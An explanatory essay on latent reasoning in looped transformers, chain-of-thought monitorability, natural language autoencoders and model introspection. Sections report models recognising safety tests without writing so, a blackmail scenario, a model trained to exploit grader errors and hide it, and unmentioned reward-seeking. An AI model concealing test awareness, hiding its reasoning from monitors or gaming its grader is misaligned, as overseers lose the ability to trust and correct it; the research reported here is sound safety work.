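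Huginn carries its state from one loop to the next but normally starts each new token from fresh random numbers. It can still use earlier tokens' activations through attention, as any transformer can. The number of loops therefore limits how long it can reason between tokens, while Coconut can keep adding vectors for as long as an ordinary model can keep adding tokens.

Engineers can also combine the designs. Huginn needed one or two fewer loops when Geiping and colleagues started each token from the previous token's final state. Raschka describes a "full-bandwidth transformer" from August 2026, which gives each new pass both the last word and the vector that produced it. A version with a billion parameters wrote shorter solutions to math problems without losing accuracy, but this effect disappeared once the model also learned to follow instructions.

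### How much more a vector can hold

A common argument for latent reasoning is that words are too narrow a channel. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token can carry at most

log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits.

A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers has room for

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits,

or nearly 4,000 times as much. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Space*, add that most words in a chain of thought are there to make the text hang together and contribute little to the reasoning.

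The usable difference is far smaller. The figure of 65,536 bits counts every possible setting of the numbers, but the layers that read the vector can't respond differently to each one. If they can distinguish only four levels of each number, that leaves two bits per number, or 8,192 bits in total. The numbers also tend to rise and fall together. If the vector can vary in only 200 independent ways, with four levels for each, it carries 400 bits, which would fit into 24 tokens. The four levels and the 200 ways are invented for illustration.

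The model also calculates the vector from text it already has, so the vector contains no new facts about the problem. It saves the model from repeating work, and the results worth saving are often small. The order of five cups, for example, needs only seven bits. In later passes, the model can already read the vectors of earlier tokens through attention, layer by layer, so the 17-bit limit applies only to what goes from the top of the model back to the bottom.

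A model can also write more than one token. In the math test, GPT-2's written steps took about 23 tokens, which can carry fewer than 400 bits with its vocabulary of about 50,000. Coconut used six vectors, which can hold more than 70,000 bits even in the smallest GPT-2, but it did worse than the written steps. A larger model might learn to use the space better.

Vectors may have a bigger advantage for things that are hard to put into words. Geiping and colleagues hope that latent reasoning will capture spatial thinking and physical intuition. Grade-school math is a bad test of this advantage, because numerals already express the intermediate results exactly.

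### Looping at equal compute

Looped models look best when compared with ordinary models that have the same number of parameters. But running one block four times takes about as much computation as running four different blocks once, so the looped model uses more compute in this comparison.

Training Huginn took nearly as much compute per token as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. It performed roughly as well as the first OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and worse than later OLMo models. OLMo-7B learned from about three times as much text, but Huginn still used nearly one and a half times as much total training compute. Huginn was much better than OLMo-7B at math and worse on HellaSwag, at least partly because its training text contained so much math and code. Geiping and colleagues also trained a version without loops, which did far worse at math, but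 it ran the middle block only once and so used much less compute.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained two models named Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, that each use four loops. They report that these match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. Per token, the larger Ouro does about as much calculation as an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters. But it used less training compute overall than Qwen3, one of its main 8-billion-parameter rivals, because it learned from only 7.7 trillion tokens and Qwen3 learned from 36 trillion. The training data also differed, so we can't tell from the scores how much the loops contributed. In more controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that looping helped a model combine facts but not store more of them.

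Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, made a cleaner comparison. Across 116 training runs, every model put each token through 20 layers, but in some models many of these were repeats. The ordinary models were better at predicting new text at every compute budget. Schwethelm and colleagues summarized the value of looping as an effective number of parameters,

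N_eff = N_once + r^0.46 × N_loop,

where N_once counts the parameters outside the loop, N_loop counts those inside it, and r is the number of loops. If a repeated layer were as useful as a new one, the exponent would be 1, and four loops would make the looped parameters count four times. With 0.46, they count about 1.9 times. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four loops predicted text as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but training it took as much compute as training an ordinary one with a billion.

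The exponent also depends on the model's design and training. It fell to 0.38 when the model learned from only the last few loops, a shortcut that Geiping and colleagues had used to save memory. It rose to 0.65 when the model had several parallel channels for passing information between loops. So some of the disadvantage comes from the particular design.

Looping works better in *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Developers can add parameters to these models to make up for repeating layers, without adding much calculation per token. *SMELT* (2026) compared looped and ordinary models with nearly equal calculation per token, parameter counts and memory for earlier text. Models that ran the middle half of their layers twice reached the same prediction error as ordinary models with 6.8–18.0% less training compute.

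*Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger looped model, Loopie, which has 20 billion parameters, uses 2 billion of them for each token and runs every layer twice. After about 600 billion tokens of training, it overtook an ordinary model that has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token. Gao and colleagues gave the two models equal training time, but they estimate that Loopie does about 1.4 times as much calculation per token. It can do this in the same time because it stores fewer layers, which frees memory and lets the chips process bigger batches. The design saves money for anyone who pays for chips by the hour, but the result is weaker evidence that repeated layers reason better.

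Both teams found that two loops were the best use of compute. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026), a small model with four or five loops matched one about twice its size on reasoning tests at equal training compute, but did worse than it overall. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each extra loop also delays every token and, in standard software, uses more memory. Researchers are still testing more loops, and *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) describes tests with up to six at nearly equal compute.

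Even if six loops turn out to be worthwhile, they would replace very little written reasoning, because they multiply a model's serial depth by at most six, while 1,000 written tokens multiply it by 1,000.

### What OpenAI has said about GPT-6 Astra

About two days before GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, The Information reported, based on inside information, that the model uses recurrent depth, meaning it repeats its layers. Raschka reviewed the evidence soon afterwards and found no official confirmation.

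OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then wrote that the depth of the computation in its current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If he is right, Astra can't be running a GPT-4-sized stack of layers dozens of times for each token, but it could still run some layers more than once. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, for example, Astra could have up to 200 different layers, 100 layers that run twice, or 50 that run four times. Raschka thinks some form of looping is highly likely, partly because it has worked in published research, but agrees that Pachocki's statement would also fit an ordinary model with more layers.

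Astra still writes a chain of thought. According to its safety document, this text is somewhat less useful for monitoring than the previous model's, mostly because it is shorter and less informative. Looping could contribute to that, but Raschka points out that more capable models tend to need fewer words. For instance, GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol at similar performance. Astra's high scores without written steps could likewise come from looping or from better training.

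Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) says monitoring is getting harder for three reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which developers have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without putting it into words. OpenAI has an interest in reassuring people about its design, but the third reason isn't very reassuring, because it applies even to models without loops. The essay also says much of a model's capability comes from its written reasoning, which fits a model that does a little more reasoning between words but still relies on them.

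### Why models still reason in text

Text is easier to train on than vectors because a document already contains all its tokens, so a model can learn to predict the 10th and the 500th at the same time. Coconut has to compute its vectors in order because each one depends on the one before, so training with six vectors takes seven passes in a row. A looped model avoids most of this problem because each loop processes all the tokens together.

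Text's advantage in training comes from chips that do many calculations at once, so it depends on present engineering. It is smaller in reinforcement learning, where a model has to generate its attempts one step at a time whether they consist of words or vectors. The advantage therefore shrinks as reinforcement learning takes up more of a model's training. But text keeps some advantage even in reinforcement learning, because once an attempt is finished, the software can process all its tokens together when it adjusts the weights.

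Loops can also make training unstable. A small disturbance that grows 10% with each loop is 21 times larger after 32 loops, while one that shrinks 10% with each loop falls to about 3% of its original size. Geiping and colleagues' first full-scale attempt ended with the model producing the same vector for every token. In the second, the model learned to ignore the previous loop's output, so 32 loops were no better than one. The third worked after they changed how the layers rescale their numbers and made the training adjustments smaller. Zhu and colleagues cut Ouro from eight loops to four when its error began to spike.

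This is also an engineering problem, and Huginn shows that engineers can solve it, at least for moderately sized models. Brains have recurrent connections and still learn. Large-scale reinforcement learning could make the effort worthwhile if looped models solved more problems per hour of chip time. Results so far are mixed. Zhu and colleagues got no significant improvement from reinforcement learning, partly because fast text-generation software is designed for models that use the same number of steps for every token. Gao and colleagues used it at scale on Loopie, but Loopie also writes out its reasoning.

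Text has a further advantage: people have written down much of their reasoning, including proofs, repair manuals and arguments about chess, while nobody has a comparable collection of useful vectors. Coconut had to learn from written solutions first, and without them, reasoning in vectors worked no better than answering immediately. In that experiment, Coconut needed words to develop latent reasoning but not to use it later, much as S.A. could still solve puzzles after losing most of his language.

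This reason comes from human history, so better chips won't remove it, but it doesn't apply to intelligence in general. A system that learns from people's records will probably start with language, while one that learned entirely from its own experience would have no reason to. A serious counterargument is that reinforcement learning can reward methods that nobody has written down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) says that models already use some words in idiosyncratic ways. However, reinforcement learning can only change which tokens a text-based model writes. Developers would have to change the model's design to make it reason in vectors.

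Error correction, which Roger counted as an advantage of tokens, is the best candidate for a fact about intelligence. It matters more as reasoning gets longer. Suppose a model keeps a running total in a vector, and each step adds a random error of about 0.1. After 100 steps, the total is typically off by about 1, so the answer is more likely wrong than right. If the model writes a whole number after every step, rounding removes each error unless it is larger than 0.5, which would almost never happen. The drawback, as *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out, is that an early choice may be a mistake.

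Any mind that reasons in many steps with imprecise parts needs a way to stop errors from building up. A network could do this without English, or even written symbols, by learning to pull its activations back to a limited set of stable values. Huginn's training encourages something similar, since its state should settle in the same place whatever random numbers it starts from. With enough reinforcement learning, a model might develop a reliable internal code of this kind, because attempts with fewer errors earn more reward.

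Developers also want to read what their models are doing. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the content of the chain of thought, so that training gives a model no direct reason to hide bad intentions there. But a model could be just as intelligent if nobody could follow its reasoning. If large-scale reinforcement learning made vectors much faster or more capable than text, a company that insisted on readable reasoning could fall behind. Pachocki evidently takes this possibility seriously, and said the statement about Astra's depth was an attempt to prevent "a race into unmonitorability". Developers don't yet have to choose between readable reasoning and keeping up with competitors, because looping saves at most 18% of training compute in the best-controlled comparisons, and a model that runs its layers twice can still write out its reasoning.

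## Putting internal states into words on demand

If models do more of their reasoning in vectors, people will need a translation to follow it. Cannell conceded that a mind's states can be summarizable even if the mind never summarizes them, so a translation could exist even for a mind with no monologue. Researchers can test this on a language model, because they can copy any of its activations and try to build D, the procedure that turns a state into words.

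### From a vector to English and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a way to put a model's internal states into words. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code. In a *natural language autoencoder*, the code is ordinary English.

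The method uses three copies of a model. The first, the target, stays unchanged and supplies an activation h from one layer, usually about two thirds of the way up. The second, the verbalizer, receives h where it would normally receive the vector for a word, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The third, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and produces a vector ĥ. Training rewards the verbalizer when ĥ is close to h, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h. Nobody knows what h means, but the training doesn't depend on knowing it.

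The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where E is the average over many activations and h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ would score 0, and perfect rebuilding would score 1. For three Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This doesn't mean that 60–80% of the model's thoughts fit into English, since a copy of a photograph can get 95% of the pixels right and still leave out a note on the kitchen table. It's also unclear why the rest is missing. It might be hard to put into words, or the verbalizer might lack the skill or the space to describe it, because its descriptions are under 500 tokens long.

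The reward doesn't require readable English either. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the scores rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained the verbalizer to imitate summaries in which another Claude model guessed what a language model would be thinking about as it read a text. That step alone brought the score to 0.3–0.4. To check for a hidden code, they also paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. These changes lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information is in the descriptions' meaning rather than their exact wording.

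### Editing a description to change behavior

A better test of a description is whether changing it changes what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The new line ended in a mouse rhyme about half the time.

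The added vector might just have made the word "mouse" more likely, so another experiment is more convincing. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user then asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and added the resulting vector, odd numbers became much more common. The edit didn't mention any number, so it can't have worked by making a particular number more likely. However, the original behavior is fragile, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it in the public version of the model.

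The descriptions also helped researchers find bad training examples, a finding that anyone with the data could check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This made the researchers suspect the training data, where they found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

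### Recognizing a test without saying so

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test. But a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

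Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs of this awareness in 16% of cases in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 16 tests in all. In ten, the descriptions showed awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never put it in writing.

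The researchers got these percentages by taking descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counting the model as aware if any of them mentioned a test. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, the model would be counted as aware in about 5% of transcripts. The comparisons between tests and real use are therefore more reliable than the percentages.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model thinks it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect whether it thinks so. The descriptions mentioned tests more often when the researchers added a vector associated with being tested, and less often when they subtracted it. Rewriting test questions to sound like real requests lowered the rate of these mentions or left it unchanged. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a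 state tracking artificial-sounding prompts or exam formatting would respond the same way. They are right that the experiments don't establish that the model believes it is being tested, but the results show that it distinguishes tests from real use in some way that it often doesn't mention in its writing.

Content can be absent from the written reasoning even when it is easy to express. "This looks like a test" is a short English sentence, and Opus 4.6 writes similar things in other transcripts, so difficulty putting it into words can't explain its absence here.

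In the blackmail test, however, the written reasoning mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions did. This was partly because the descriptions were taken at 50 random tokens, which can easily miss the relevant few in a reply thousands of tokens long. But even descriptions taken right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. Each description covers one layer at one token, so it doesn't summarize everything the model is doing.

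### What accurate rebuilding doesn't check

The descriptions often contain invented details. For the couplet, one description quoted a phrase about wearing a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions got general themes right more often than specific details, and that claims repeated over several tokens were more often true. False claims about the text remained common throughout training. Readers can catch these by looking at the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way.

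Šekrst and Geld argue that scoring a description by how well a model's internal state can be rebuilt from it rewards identifying the state rather than explaining it correctly. Suppose a description reads, "This state responds to words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news." The reconstructor may need only the first half to find the right vector, in which case the second half could be false without affecting the score.

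Later work supports them. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained translators for a small model, Qwen3-8B. As training continued, the rebuilt vectors kept getting more accurate, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying how the model solved a math problem. A short extra training phase that rewarded true claims and penalized false ones made the descriptions more accurate, though only claims a judge could check against the text counted.

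The verbalizer's explanation may also include information that the activation doesn't contain. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known errors in the automated grader used in its training, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An AI auditor with a natural language autoencoder discovered the motive in 12–15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with under 3% when it had only other tools. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered model, so it may have supplied some of the explanation from its own weights. An auditor can use the answer either way, but this possibility makes it weaker evidence about what any particular activation contained.

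### What the model can't report by itself

Bazzani and Mossing's results also show that "could be put into words" has two meanings. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period a book was written in, and the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. The model received either the text or descriptions of four to eight of its own activations from reading it. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of asking.

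The activations apparently contained information that the model, when asked directly, couldn't put into words as well as an outside translator could, if at all. This may be a limit of small models, since the much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested more directly whether models can describe their own states. Lindsey told Claude models that researchers might inject "thoughts" into their activations, and asked whether they noticed one. On some trials, he added a vector for a concept such as "dust", so he could check the models' answers against what he had added.

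With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own text. In some failures, the concept still affected what the model wrote. After Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and then wrote that the ocean remained calm.

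Models seem to notice a change to their internal states more easily than they identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. One of them, Qwen3-235B, reported an injection in up to 54% of trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. About three quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. Some of the detections may also reflect a tendency to say yes. In one setting, the altered Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injections more often.

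In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials that used the prompt to push a model towards a concept, without directly altering its activations. Four open models often reported these trials as injections, even when the instructions explained the difference. They responded to something unusual without distinguishing whether the prompt or an injection had caused it. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models, which did best in Lindsey's experiments.

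Lindsey also tested models that had only been trained to predict text, and none of them reported injections more often when there was one than when there wasn't. These models write fluent English, so the result is evidence against Cannell's inference that a system that uses language has a summary of its own states. The evidence is only moderately strong because such models are also bad at following instructions. Further training can bring out the ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that detection rose by 53% when researchers suppressed activity linked to refusing requests, and by 75% when they added a specially trained vector.

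### Explaining a choice

Explaining a choice is harder than reporting a thought, because the thinker may never have noticed the cause. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes tests that change something in a model's situation, then have another model read the chain of thought to find out why the behavior changed. Across the 13 evaluations that include these tests, most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, especially when they reasoned at length. But results were very poor on one test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user. How often the writing includes the real reason therefore depends heavily on what the reason is. In Anthropic's experiment with even and odd numbers, the writing never included it.

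OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint. This made monitoring easier, though more of the useful information appeared in the new chain of thought than in the answer to the user. Like the warehouse planner, the models gave an explanation only when asked. However, they could still read their earlier reasoning, so they may have inferred the cause from the transcript, as another reader could, which Lindsey doesn't count as introspection.

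People often do something similar. According to Šekrst and Geld, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't observe the processes behind their judgments and that, when asked for a reason, they fall back on general beliefs about why people do such things. In a later experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the faces before asking participants to explain their choice. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

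Lindsey got a comparable result with Claude. He forced a model to reply "bread" where the word made no sense, and the model then called it an accident. When he also planted the concept of bread in the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intended. So the model used its earlier state to judge the word, even though Lindsey had tampered with that state. People don't rely only on the choice they are shown either. In another study of swapped choices, misleading feedback influenced people more when their own evidence for the decision was weak.

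Psychologists have objected that Nisbett and Wilson compared individual reports with effects measured across groups. If an item's position on a table sways three shoppers in ten, the other seven are right to say it didn't sway them. The experiment with faces avoids this problem because the researchers knew what each participant had chosen.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon distinguished reporting what one was attending to from explaining why one did something. An analysis of 94 studies found that simply thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on accuracy. Having to describe or explain one's thinking did change performance, so asking people to explain their thinking may alter it.

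The thinker's internal state may not even contain an accurate explanation. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each right answer, then one with the square next to a wrong answer. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again to find out whether the square had caused the mistake. A judge then tried to work this out from a translator's description of the model's activations. None of their changes to the translator helped much, and neither did training beyond an early point. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model *would* have answered without the square. If so, even a perfect translation wouldn't reveal why the model got the question wrong.

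Other states contain the relevant information but are hard to put into words. A woman can pick her cousin out of a crowd, yet be unable to describe the cousin's face well enough for a stranger to do it. She can ride a bicycle without being able to say how she keeps her balance. These examples support Wentworth's doubt that most thoughts can be summarized, at least for faces and skills. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the same possibility for models. A model with a hidden trigger for some behavior may be unable to name the trigger, even though researchers can detect it by other means.

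### A translator outside the model

Natural language autoencoders could let people monitor an AI's thinking, as Cannell wanted, without requiring the AI to have a monologue. But at 500 tokens per description, translating one layer of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything longer impractical, so for now people have to choose which parts to translate.

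The target model never reads these descriptions, so it would give exactly the same answers if engineers switched the translator off. An accurate description therefore shows that a state can be summarized from outside, but not that the model itself has a verbal summary layer. A weather service could train a similar pair of networks to describe satellite readings and rebuild them from the descriptions, even though the weather itself involves no language.

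A description in English also doesn't show that the model reasons in English. The verbalizer writes English because researchers trained it on English summaries, and the reconstructor does almost as well when the description is translated into French. The activation at the end of "grab it" may represent a rabbit, a rhyme and a plan to use them in the next line without containing a sentence in any language.

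## What convergence between minds would show

People and leading language models have very different hardware, yet both put some of their reasoning into words. Someone on Cannell's side could treat this as a sign of *convergence*, the biologists' term for the independent evolution of the same design. Birds, bats and insects evolved wings separately, which suggests that wings are a good way to fly and not a quirk of one family. Similarly, if very different minds keep developing an inner monologue, perhaps intelligence tends to produce one.

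Wentworth argued briefly that people's inner monologues are some evidence that other minds would have them. A stronger version of the argument adds that the most general machines so far also reason in words. But even many such examples could suggest only that minds without words are hard to build, not that they are impossible.

### Ten cases that count as one

A shared feature is much better evidence of its own usefulness if each case arrived at it independently. If ten households on a street bake the same lemon cake, the recipe may be exceptionally good, or one household may have copied it for the other nine. The households also need to have had a choice. If the local shop stocks only one cake mix, ten identical cakes don't show that anyone prefers it. The shared feature also has to do the same job in every case. Penguins have wings but can't fly, so they are no evidence that wings are good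 for flying.

A small calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose there are only two hypotheses. On one, words are the usual outcome, and 90% of general intelligences come to reason in them. On the other, words are one option among several, and 30% do. Someone starts by giving the first hypothesis a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. Each independent case of a mind that reasons in words multiplies the odds by

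0.9 / 0.3 = 3.

One case raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. Ten independent cases multiply the original odds by 3¹⁰ = 59,049, which makes the first hypothesis almost certain.

Now suppose the ten cases share a source. The first mind developed freely, but each of the other nine had a 95% chance of copying it and a 5% chance of developing on its own. If the first mind reasons in words, the chance that any one of the others does too is

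0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.995 if words are the usual outcome, and

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.965 if they are one option among several.

Each of these nine cases multiplies the odds by only 0.995 / 0.965 ≈ 1.031. All ten cases together multiply the odds by 3 × 1.031⁹ ≈ 3.95, which raises the probability of the first hypothesis to about 50%. The nine cases together provide about a quarter as much evidence as one independent case.

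Even the human case probably shifts the odds by less than a factor of 3. Any species that debates whether intelligence needs words already has a language, so people were bound to find language in the first general intelligence they examined. A species with a language may well talk to itself silently whether or not general intelligence needs to reason in language, so it isn't very surprising that people do.

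### What language models add

Language models from four companies aren't four independent cases, because they learned to write from people's text, and from much of the same text as one another. Some, such as the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, also learned from reasoning that another model had written.

Language models have little alternative to reasoning in human language, because a standard transformer has to write tokens to do long serial work, and its training makes human language by far the easiest thing for it to write. Words also serve only partly the same function in transformers and brains, since a transformer needs them for extra serial depth and a brain doesn't.

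A model can explain its reasoning as a person would even when it reasons differently. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out the steps. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. It had probably learned that explanation from people's writing and developed its own way of adding, so a common source explains the similar words better than a common way of thinking does.

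Language models are good evidence for the weaker claim that a system very unlike a brain can achieve a lot by reasoning in words. Like Cannell's examples of able people with inner monologues, they show that reasoning this way is compatible with high ability.

### Crows, apes and octopuses

Animals are much more independent of one another than language models are. The ancestors of crows and mammals separated about 320 million years ago, according to the review *Time in mind*, and those of octopuses and vertebrates over 550 million years ago. As far as anyone knows, only humans among these animals have a natural language with a range close to that of English.

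New Caledonian crows are among the best studied. Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, gave them problems in which each stage was out of sight of the others, so the crows had to remember what was at the next stage and where it was. A crow had to take a tool to the right apparatus, use it to get a second tool, and then use the second tool to reach food, while avoiding distractions such as an apparatus containing a useless tool. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* describes this as planning up to three steps ahead.

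In another experiment, reported in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020), Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues showed crows an apparatus containing food. Five minutes later the crows could choose one of five objects, and ten minutes after that they could get at the apparatus. Boeckle and colleagues conclude that the crows chose tools for a specific future event. Crows also seem to understand something about causes. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* mentions evidence that they can infer an object's weight from how it moves in the wind.

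Researchers disagree about how much foresight such experiments show. Western scrub jays hid food in places where they had learned to expect none the next morning, but *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* notes that Canada jays didn't. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* adds that critics doubt whether even the successful jays have foresight like a person's. A bird might have learned to prefer certain places without imagining the next morning. This explanation is harder to apply to the three-step tool problems, since the crows had to combine the steps correctly.

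Apes pass many similar tests, but they are weaker evidence of convergence with humans because they share most of their evolutionary history with us. They are more useful for showing what a brain built much like a human's can do without language. Chimpanzees, for example, can choose tools and manage alliances.

Octopuses are the most distant case. Some carry coconut shells to shelter in later, which *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* describes as coming close to mental time travel. Their relatives the cuttlefish can remember the circumstances in which they learned something, though they have no hippocampus, the structure that supports such memories in mammals. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* notes that cephalopods, the group that includes both, tend to live short and largely solitary lives. Complex behavior therefore doesn't seem to require a rich social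 life, let alone conversation. However, the *NSF Workshop Report* warns that much of the older research on octopuses was anecdotal and fell short of the standards for research on vertebrates.

We also don't know whether these animals all solve similar problems in the same way. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* criticizes the common assumption that many lineages evolved the same general intelligence, the way several evolved wings. An octopus that picks up a shell and a crow that picks up a stick might succeed by quite different means. So it is risky to say that they converged on one way of thinking, but this doesn't weaken the case that animals can plan without English. They may still have a language of thought, which tests like these can't detect.

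No other animal's intelligence comes close to being as general as a human's. A crow that plans three steps to reach food can't apply the same skill to tax law or bridge design. According to *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, elephants, whales and some birds separately evolved abilities much like those of apes, whereas human intelligence appeared late and only once. So ape-like abilities evolved repeatedly without language, and the only lineage that went much further has language.

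This pattern fits Lupyan and colleagues' view that human intelligence owes less to individual brainpower than to language and culture. A vocabulary contains thousands of useful ideas that earlier generations discovered, and a child can learn them far more easily than she could reinvent them. Even a clever crow can learn much less from earlier generations. But humans are a single case, so we can't tell which of their many differences from other animals mattered most. Even if language mattered most, people may have needed it to learn from one another rather than to think.

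### Do networks form the same picture of the world?

Researchers have also looked for convergence inside artificial networks. A network represents each picture or sentence as a vector, and usually gives similar vectors to things it treats as similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks improve, these similarities converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from text and others from images. They named it after Plato, who thought that people perceive only a shadow of a deeper reality.

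Their reasoning is that words and pictures are different records of the same events. For an idealized world, they proved that certain training methods lead to vectors that satisfy

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c.

Here f(a) is the vector for a, the dot product measures how similar two vectors are, P(a, b) is the chance of finding a and b close together, and c is a constant. If beaches and gulls appear together ten times as often as they would by chance, they should get similar vectors whether the network learned from travel writing or holiday photos. The proof requires every event to match exactly one picture and one description, which is far from true of real captions. Huh and colleagues themselves ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech."

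"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tested its hypothesis by comparing vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture and its caption, it found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many of the ten matched. Better language models matched vision models more closely. But the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two matches in ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance.

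*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) later showed that larger models can look more alike just because of their size. Longer vectors raise some similarity scores even when two networks have nothing in common. Deeper models also have more layers to compare, so their best match tends to score higher by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs and measuring how much similarity remained. After this correction, measures of overall structure largely stopped rising with model size, but models still agreed on which items were neighbors. They call this narrower claim "Aristotelian".

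*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that even agreement about neighbors is rather coarse. In a collection of 1,024 items, a car's nearest neighbor may be another vehicle because nothing closer is available. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbor may be a car photographed from the same angle in a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car in a language model. When Koepke and colleagues expanded the collection to 15 million items, the score for agreement between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between vision and language models stayed stable only when the number of neighbors grew with the collection, to 1% of all items.

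They also tested whether missing detail in the captions explained the low agreement between language and vision models. Longer captions increased agreement up to about 100–250 words, but it then leveled off well below the agreement between two vision models. Recent language models did better than earlier ones on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but their agreement with vision models leveled off instead of continuing the original trend.

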